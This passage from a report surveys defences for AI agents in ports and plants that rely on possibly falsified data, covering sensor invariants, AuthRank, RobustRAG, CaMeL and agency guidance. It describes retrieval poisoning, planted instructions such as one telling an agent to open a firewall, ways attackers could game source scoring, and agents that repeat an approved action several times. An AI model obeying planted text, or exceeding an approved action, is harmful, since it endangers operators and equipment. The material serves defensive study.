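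Britain has one eLoran station, which provides time but not position, and plans to have six, according to RNTF's *UK and France Renew Ties, Resilient PNT, eLoran a Key Part*. In November 2025 the government committed £71 million to begin the work, according to its announcement *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025) sets targets of a first service by the start of 2028 and a full one by 2030, but states that these dates are not a firm commitment. France has said it will join the British effort, according to RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026). That article also describes a Canadian proposal, but it comes from a manager at Nautel, a company that belongs to RNTF, so it is weak evidence of what Canada will build.

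The European Space Agency has also opened a project on how an eLoran user can tell when a position is unreliable, which regulators would need to know before ships could depend on eLoran. The ground makes positions less accurate, because it slows the signal by an amount that varies from place to place. ESA's *Final Presentation of UK Time Distribution (NAVISP EL3-017)* (2025) describes a project to measure and model that delay. An agent in a British port can't count on eLoran positions in 2026. Even a complete network would only tell an honest crew where their ship is, and the port would benefit only once the ship broadcast that position.

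Other researchers use existing signals. Zak Kassas, an electrical engineer who develops alternatives to GPS, argues in The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that receivers can work out positions from satellite-internet and mobile-phone signals without the operators' involvement. The satellite signals would be more useful to a ship in mid-ocean, out of reach of land stations.

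### Physical relations between sensors

Plant engineers have a similar choice between checking a reading against another instrument and checking it against physics. Physics-based detectors use invariants, relations that hold whenever the plant works normally. Much of the research uses Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant in Singapore built for security experiments. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes two kinds of invariant there. One applies in a particular state: when a valve is open, for example, the meter behind it should register flow. The other always applies, like the volume balance of a tank. The detector raises an alarm when the average gap between the estimated level $\hat x$ and the reported level $y$ is too large:

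$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat x(i) - y(i)| > \epsilon$$

Averaging over $n$ readings keeps one noisy value from setting off the alarm, at the cost of a delay.

An invariant that must hold at all times is loose because it has to allow everything the plant ever does. *SAIN*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper by Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, therefore derives separate limits for each state. Tank 4 may hold anything from empty to full over a month, but while both its valves are shut the level should barely move. SAIN analyzes the controller's program to find the states and the variables that matter in each, then sets the limits from two days of normal records. A monitor inside the controller checks every outside request to change a value, refuses those that break a limit, and alerts the operator.

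Abbas and colleagues ran their tests on a miniature factory and a simulated chemical plant. They ran both for eight days without attacks to count false alarms, then for two days with 17 attacks, nine of which falsified sensor values in the controller's memory. They also rebuilt two earlier methods for comparison.

| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms, factory | False alarms, chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
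| SAIN | 17 of 17 | 2% | 1% |
| Temporal limits, based on VetPLC | 6 of 17 | 25% | 1% |
| Limits from data alone, based on Feng and colleagues | 5 of 17 | 51% | 2% |

False alarms differed only in the factory, whose robots move through many distinct steps. Four of the attacks changed values gradually to imitate normal behaviour. In one, the attacker raised a robot's reported rotation by about 2 units per controller cycle, and the monitor stopped the attack when the value reached 30.1, just above the limit of 30. Each cycle lasted about 37 milliseconds, so this took less than a second. The monitor lengthened the factory controller's cycle by about 3%.

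These results apply to an attacker who has taken over an operator's screen and sends requests to the controller from there. Abbas and colleagues exclude anyone who can tamper with a physical sensor or replace the controller's built-in software. In Lviv, the attackers changed parameters by remote command, which this kind of monitor is meant to prevent, but they also replaced the built-in software. The monitor would check requests from an AI agent in the same way as those from a hijacked screen, and would refuse a command that made no sense in the plant's current state. Like a validator that relies on the same gauge, it would still accept a delivery ordered because of a false level reading.

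Writing invariants by hand takes time, and language models can help. *InvarLLM* (2024) uses one to propose physical relations, then keeps only those that fit the plant's data. It found 29 attacks in the SWaT records and 13 in those from WADI, a related testbed for water distribution, with no false alarms. SWaT's records are usually described as containing 36 attacks, so 29 would be about four in five. The SWaT attacks span four days, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about five a week, which operators at a real plant would notice.

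Using a language model as the detector itself has gone much worse than using one to help build the detector, as InvarLLM does. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports a 2026 test at RWTH Aachen University, also on SWaT data. Monitoring the whole process took more memory than the computer's 96 gigabytes. When the researchers had the model monitor separate parts of the plant, it raised alerts almost constantly, and nobody could tell why it had raised any particular alert. An operator would do better to let the model suggest checks and let ordinary software run them.

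The same researchers found that the best way to convert readings into categories for a detector depended on how the detector was scored. One method had the highest accuracy, another caught the largest share of attacks, and a third did best when the score also counted timing. A buyer who sees only one figure can't tell which method a vendor chose.

### Objections, and what answers them

The most basic objection to cross-checking is that the sources may share a hidden dependency. eLoran is meant to replace satellite navigation, yet its stations need very accurate clocks, and satellite signals are a convenient way to set them. SpaceWar reports that, for this reason, a British project called TOUCAN is testing a separate link between an eLoran transmitter and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's timekeeper. Spatial Source's *UK to test alternative to GNSS timing signals* (2026) adds that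 the link will use a commercial communications satellite. The British government also notes that mobile networks need timing signals, so a position from phone masts may depend on GPS as well. Engineers can find such dependencies by switching off GPS in a test and seeing which supposedly independent sources fail.

False alarms are a more everyday problem. Suppose a terminal's staff make 100 legitimate changes a day and SAIN's 2% false-alarm rate holds there. The monitor would refuse two of them daily, or 730 a year. If a real attack happens once a year, operators would learn that refusals are almost always false alarms, and somebody would eventually ask for a way to bypass the monitor. Fung (2024) interviewed engineers, vendors and consultants who deal with plant alarms and found that the barriers to using machine-learning detectors included low trust in the technology, technical capability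 and regulation. Wireless interference can also cause false alarms. In the Aachen researchers' simulation, it roughly tripled the variation in message timing while the process ran as before, enough to set off detectors that watch timing.

Requiring two different detectors to agree makes false alarms much rarer if their errors are independent. But if each independently catches 90% of attacks, both will catch only 81%. An operator can avoid much of that loss by running a simple check when one detector raises an alarm and shutting down only when both do. An alarm is also more useful if it shows which sensor caused it, but *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* found that methods for identifying that sensor work less well than earlier papers suggested, partly because detectors tend to raise the alarm either at once or long after an attack has begun.

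Models also become outdated as pumps wear, gauges age and plants change products. SAIN's pressure limits in the chemical plant were only 7 units apart, at around 55,300, so a small change in the sensor would put accurate readings outside them. Abbas and colleagues needed about two and a half hours of computing to derive the factory's limits and half an hour for the chemical plant's, so engineers can recalculate them quickly. But if somebody was already falsifying readings during the two days of normal records, the new limits would treat the false values as normal. Engineers should therefore check the instruments against a hand-held gauge or a tape before they collect new records, and keep the old limits so they can see what changed.

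The last objection is that attackers can also deceive the detector by making all the values it reads agree. Better statistics can't solve this. An operator can instead wire one level switch to a separate display, or have staff take manual readings at times outsiders can't predict. Either measure won't stop a determined insider, but it forces the attacker to deceive people and equipment in more than one place.

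### What to do when sources disagree

Suppose tank 4 overflows at 12 metres, and its gauge shows 9 while the flow meters imply 11. The agent can act safely without knowing which is right by using the reading that makes the worst outcome less likely. It should assume 11 when deciding whether to accept diesel, and 9 when deciding whether there is enough to load a truck. Many operations can continue while somebody climbs up to measure the level with a tape.

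If neither reading allows the next step, the agent should move to a safe state that engineers have defined in advance, which is often different from stopping. Shutting the inlet valve while a tanker's pumps are still running can send a damaging surge of pressure through the pipeline, so the ship has to stop pumping first. For the heating system in Lviv on a night below freezing, the safe response to a doubtful water temperature would have been to keep heating within the limits of the boilers' own protection. A ship's navigation agent may have to keep the ship moving. Levy and colleagues describe how false AIS messages can set off a collision warning and lead a crew into an evasive turn, which could run the ship aground in shallow water. In December 2019, messages from invented Dutch warships filled the area off Elba. A later simulation suggested that a nearby ship's bridge display would have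 shown it on a collision course with more than a dozen vessels. If radar shows nothing where AIS reports a ship, slowing down and looking is usually safer than a sharp turn, because a small boat may return only a weak echo.

Stopping has a price, which a simple calculation can weigh. If $p$ is the probability that a report is false, $H$ the harm from acting on a false one, and $C$ the cost of stopping when the report is true, then stopping is worthwhile when

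$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}.$$

If a halted delivery costs £20,000 and an overflow costs £5 million, the agent should halt once the chance of a false reading exceeds about 0.4%. The agent may also have to decide whether to hold a berth for a tanker that may not be at its reported position. If wrongly turning the tanker away costs £20,000 and an empty berth costs £5,000, the agent should refuse only when it is more than 80% sure that the position is false. A single threshold would be badly wrong for at least one of these decisions.

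The calculation treats $p$ as fixed, but an attacker can raise it to make the agent stop. According to a South Korean politician cited by RNTF, North Korea jammed GPS on 78 days in 2024 and 248 days in 2025. A Korean port agent that stopped whenever satellite positions looked unreliable would have stopped on about two days out of three in 2025. The UK government estimates that a 24-hour loss of satellite navigation would cost the British economy £1.4 billion, and operators whose agents all stopped at the first sign of interference would cause part of that cost themselves.

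Ports can limit this by stopping only the operations that depend on the disputed source. If satellite positions are in doubt, a terminal can keep pumping between its own tanks and can bring in ships that it tracks by radar, with a pilot on board. Its staff need to have practised this and to know which decisions pass to them and how long they have to make them.

Once the sources agree again, the agent should repair its records before carrying on. Levy and colleagues recommend reloading missing AIS data, reconciling altered records and noting where the data came from. For tank 4, that means marking the disputed readings in the historian so that engineers leave them out when they next recalculate the tank's normal limits.

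## Tests of source checks for reports, and limits on what an agent may do

Measuring with a tape can settle a dispute about the level in tank 4, but no instrument at the port can measure whether an address in a threat report is hostile. Researchers have therefore tested ways to judge a report by its source and by how well other documents support it. Other researchers assume that an agent will sometimes treat a false report as true, and limit what it can do next.

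### Scoring a report by its support

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), a University of Texas paper since revised, adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. PageRank scores a page highly if many other pages link to it, especially pages that score highly themselves. Threat reports rarely link to one another, so AuthRank has to infer the links.

A language model compares two documents and rates, from 0 to 1, how far the later one continues the claims of the earlier one. The software then links the later document to the earlier one and weights the link by the rating. It skips pairs whose texts have little in common, which saves computation. Jia and colleagues prefer these inferred links to real citations because a report may cite an older one only to refute it.

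Each document $i$ then receives a score:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{0.15}{n} + 0.85 \sum_{j \to i} \frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,\alpha_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, the first sum runs over the documents $j$ that link to $i$, and $w_{ji}$ is the rating of the link. Every document starts with the same small amount and passes 85% of its score to the documents it links to, in proportion to the ratings.

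After a set period, the software deducts one percentage point from a document's score for each further month of age, so that old reports don't dominate. It also adds the average score of the author's earlier documents, which lets a new report from an established author start above zero. Finally, it rescales all the scores to run from 0 to 1.

When somebody asks a question, the software finds the documents most similar to it, keeps the half with the highest scores, and gives them to the model with an instruction to prefer those with higher scores. Selecting by similarity first prevents a well-supported article on another subject from displacing a relevant one.

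Jia and colleagues tested the scores on a standard set of questions, planting one to five false documents for each question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The collection does not list authors or dates, so the test covered only the links and the basic score.

They also built a collection of about 300 excerpts from security companies, news sites and Wikipedia, and asked five questions about known hacking groups. For each question they planted ten false texts.

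| Question | True answer | Planted answer | Best genuine score | Best false score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does CozyBear work for? | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| What kind of organisation is FancyBear? | State-sponsored | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
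| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Crime | Testing a company's defences | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A criminal group | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

For the fourth question, the search returned only planted texts, all with low scores, and the model declined to answer. That is better than a false answer, but the search for the last question found a genuine article on the same group, so the planted texts had probably crowded it out of the earlier results. An attacker may be able to hide accurate reports this way even when the model doesn't repeat the false ones.

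In another trial, an imaginary attacker published a blog post saying a web domain was harmless before using the domain in an attack. Without the scores, the model repeated that the domain was benign, but with them it answered that it did not know.

These are demonstrations, as Jia and colleagues say. The five questions concern famous groups with many articles about them, which suits a method that rewards support. More importantly, the imagined attacker did not know about AuthRank. An attacker who did could write under a trusted author's name or build up a reputation first. Jia and colleagues also noticed wrong links between genuine and false documents, because the false ones contained much true information.

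### Answering from each document separately

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a search has just found. Usually the model reads them all together, so one false passage can affect everything it writes. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage alone, or say that it doesn't know, without trying to judge the sources. One false passage can then spoil only one answer.

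For multiple-choice questions, software counts the answers as votes. For free text, it extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

When the answer is chosen by vote, nothing the attacker writes can change it if the leading answer among the genuine passages is ahead by more votes than there are false passages. Suppose a search finds ten passages, one of them false. The nine genuine ones give five votes for one answer, three for another and one "I don't know". The false passage can at most narrow the count to 5 to 4. This guarantee holds against planted instructions as well as false content, and against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

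Xiang and colleagues ran the tests on 100 questions from each of several sets, with ten web passages per question, one of them controlled by the attacker. With two small open models, they could guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of the multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of the short-answer ones. The method did much better than its guarantee under the attacks they tried. On one set of news questions, planted instructions cut an undefended model's accuracy to 5%, while the keyword method kept it at 72%. The guarantee is lower because it excludes every question on which some attack might work.

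The defence made answers 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. On the news questions, the keyword method did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack, but a variant that combines the separate predictions at each step of writing lowered one model's accuracy from 69% to 62%. On written biographies, the keyword method lowered the same model's quality score from 78 to 65 out of 100, which matters to a port that wants its security agent to write summaries. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. An analyst often has to combine an address from one report with a description of the malware from another, and a model that reads each report alone can't combine them.

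### One source, or many copies of one

Only one report may describe a new threat, and AuthRank gives that report a low score unless its author has a track record. Jia and colleagues call this a real drawback, since first disclosures matter most in this field, but they did not measure how often the method would suppress a genuine one.

RobustRAG can err in the opposite direction. For short answers, its settings keep a keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers or in at least three, whichever is fewer. If all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in two answers. If five or fewer do, it needs to appear in only one, so a single false report gets through. Stricter settings would stop that report, but they would also discard a true report that appeared alone. Neither method can use support from other reports to tell a true first report from a false one, because a first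 report has no such support.

The opposite problem is a false report with plenty of apparent support. The guarantee that Xiang and colleagues give for RobustRAG depends on how many passages are false, regardless of who wrote them. If four websites republish one false report, it fills five of the ten places, and the guarantee drops to zero once half the passages are false. Galloway and colleagues found that security vendors reshare one another's findings, so an attacker may not have to arrange the copying.

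Copies can also raise an AuthRank score, because a later copy continues the claims of the earlier one and so links to it. Suppose 20 copies follow a false report, and each links equally to the original and all earlier copies, and to nothing else. By the formula above, before any adjustment, the original scores 14 times as much as a document with no links to it. A genuine report with five follow-ups, linked in the same way, scores 4.8 times as much. The ten planted texts per question in the Texas tests did not score close to the genuine sources, but Jia and colleagues reported no test on threat reports with more than ten.

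Both methods would work better if they counted origins instead of documents. RobustRAG can already group several passages to produce one answer, which Xiang and colleagues do to improve quality. If a port grouped passages by origin, a report copied ten times would count only once. This requires a record of where each report came from, which the industry often loses when it passes findings on.

Jia and colleagues suggest starting the scores from a small set of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree. Starting from a verified set would make it harder for newcomers to be heard, and a forger can meet the second requirement by inventing several authors. When a report has only one origin, a simpler option for the port is to choose a response that does little harm if the report is false. The agent could immediately search its own logs for the address and alert a person. It could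 block an unknown address for a few hours, but telephone the company before blocking a known supplier.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

An agent that accepts a false report can do harm only through its tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and acts but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no tools and can only return values.

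CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this pattern. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools, and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a written policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

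Suppose an operator asks the port's agent to add the addresses in today's threat report to the watch list. The planner writes a program that fetches the report, has the reading model extract the addresses, and adds them to the list. If the report contains a hidden instruction to open the firewall, no step in the program can carry it out. But if the report falsely names the pump maintenance firm as a threat, the reading model extracts the firm's address like any other, and the program adds it to the list. Only a policy could stop that, such as one against listing a supplier's address based on a single outside source.

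*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the test environment for agents that use tools. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an agent with no defence, more than any other defence in the comparison. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, because its planner writes programs that are longer than ordinary tool requests.

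CaMeL's effect on task completion is less clear. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, describes the loss of completed tasks as comparatively modest and the gain in security as substantial. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. An operator worried about false content needs the policies, so the larger loss is the relevant figure for the port.

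Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it. If the condition causes the program to skip the change, the variable stays unmarked, although its unchanged value reveals the secret. Information also leaks when ordinary software around the interpreter retries blocked attempts, because an attacker can learn a little from each retry.

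Their alternative attaches a label to every value and carries it through every step, with any exception written into the program where a reviewer can see it. They gave a computer-checked proof that data cannot influence a result in ways the labels forbid. An agent built this way completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The operator's policies still matter because influence that the labels permit can be harmful.

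RTBAS uses a model to decide which earlier data a tool call depends on. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that it stopped every targeted attack in AgentDojo with a small loss of usefulness. These attacks were planted instructions, so the results do not measure protection against believable false information.

A plan written in advance also works better for jobs that take the same steps every day, such as adding addresses to a list. An agent that diagnoses faults has to choose its next step from what it has just read, and CaMeL is designed to prevent that influence. For diagnosis, removing outsiders' text from the telemetry, as Pasquini and colleagues' sanitiser does, may interfere less with the agent's work.

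### Limits that don't depend on the model

Some limits work however thoroughly an attacker has deceived the agent. Each leaves something uncovered, as the table shows for the fuel terminal.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access, as at GE Vernova's gas plants | The agent opening a valve or changing the firewall | An operator follows false advice |
| Fixed list of actions | Installing software or inventing a command | The agent takes a permitted action at the wrong time |
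| Check on the details of each action | A delivery into the wrong tank, or a very large one | A normal-looking delivery into a tank that is already full |
| Human approval | Actions that look wrong to the approver | The approver relies on the same false gauge, or approves out of habit |
| Separate safety system | An overflow, whatever the agent believes | Losses that stay within the safety limits |

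These limits have to be enforced by software or hardware that the agent cannot change. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no control enforcing them. A model would usually obey such a rule, but an attacker who plants text needs it to break the rule only once. Shah and Kathrotia also cite an audit of three common frameworks for building agents. All three could restrict which tools an agent sees, but none checked the values in each request by default.

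The values matter for tank 4. Suppose its base is 10 square metres, it overflows at 12 metres, and its gauge shows 9 when the level is 11. The agent would calculate that there is room for 30 cubic metres when there is room for only 10. Permission to "start a delivery" would let it overflow the tank. If the control software capped each delivery at 5 cubic metres and required a reading from a separate instrument before the next one, the level would stop at 11.5 metres. These limits would also slow every delivery made when the gauge is correct.

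An agent may carry out one approved action several times if it retries the task, hands it to another agent or resumes after a crash. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which this happened. If a person approves 10 cubic metres and the agent delivers it three times, the level in the tank rises by 3 metres instead of 1. The remedy is to record each approval, and how often the agent has used it, where the agent can't change the record.

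Agents that keep notes between tasks can also lose track of where a claim came from. When memory systems merged an agent's old notes, they often kept a claim but dropped the restrictions on its use. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model that Shah and Kathrotia cite. Storing a label of the source's authority with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Without these labels, the port agent's note "one unconfirmed report lists this address" could become "this address is hostile".

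Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping a tamper-evident record each time data moves between the agent's prompt, memory, tools and surroundings. In 240 simulated runs, half with a deliberate fault, these records exposed 98.3% of the faults, while a log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%. The basic version typically added less than a tenth of a millisecond per record. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so the detection rate in a real plant would probably be lower. Investigators could use the records to trace a wrong delivery back to the gauge, but they would need another source to learn that the gauge was wrong.

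The strongest protection against an overflow is a level switch with its own sensor, wired to close the inlet independently of the agent and the tank's controller. The switch also has to be unreachable from the network, because the attackers in the 2026 US campaign disabled shutdown functions by changing controller programs. It can't stop an agent from cutting off the maintenance firm, sending a tanker away or emptying a tank for a ship that isn't coming. Source checks matter most for these mistakes, which cost money without triggering any safety limit.

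### What the government agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It cites reliability, since a model can invent plausible false information. The experiments with false telemetry add another reason, since even an accurate model can give a wrong answer when somebody has falsified its data.

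The agencies advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, and to test AI away from live equipment. They prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so the AI system has no standing connection back into it. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. They also advise operators to set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

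This advice would prevent several of the failures in the experiments. A one-way export would have stopped a deceived model from reaching the simulated pumps. An alternative sensor would have helped where the validator and the agent used the same false reading, provided the same fault or attacker did not affect both sensors. The guidance covers false input in much less detail. It lists prompt injection among the risks and advises operators to include adversarial inputs in their threat models, but it does not explain how to decide which feeds to trust.

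CISA (2026) announced further guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), covers agents built on language models in all kinds of organisations, including critical infrastructure. It supplements the December guidance and refers readers to that guidance for governance in OT. The agencies advise using such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad access to critical systems. By that standard, a language-model agent that schedules deliveries into a fuel tank without approval is premature.

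The May guidance is more specific about design. It recommends a list of approved tools and separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, a separation similar to the one in CaMeL. It says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. It also says that agents should account for how trustworthy each data source is, and that operators should check the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources.

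Some of the agencies' advice needs qualifying for a port or a plant. They suggest that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. If a gauge gave a wrong level, three agents that read it would agree on that level, so their approval would add little unless each had its own source. The agencies also recommend that agents stop and ask a person when uncertain. That is sensible for an office task, but stopping may not be safe in a plant, so engineers would first have to define a safe state for each operation.

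In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review the May guidance, and recommended live monitoring of agents and a way to interrupt them. None of this guidance is binding, and the December document states that it creates no requirements, so operators and their regulators decide how much of the guidance a plant follows.
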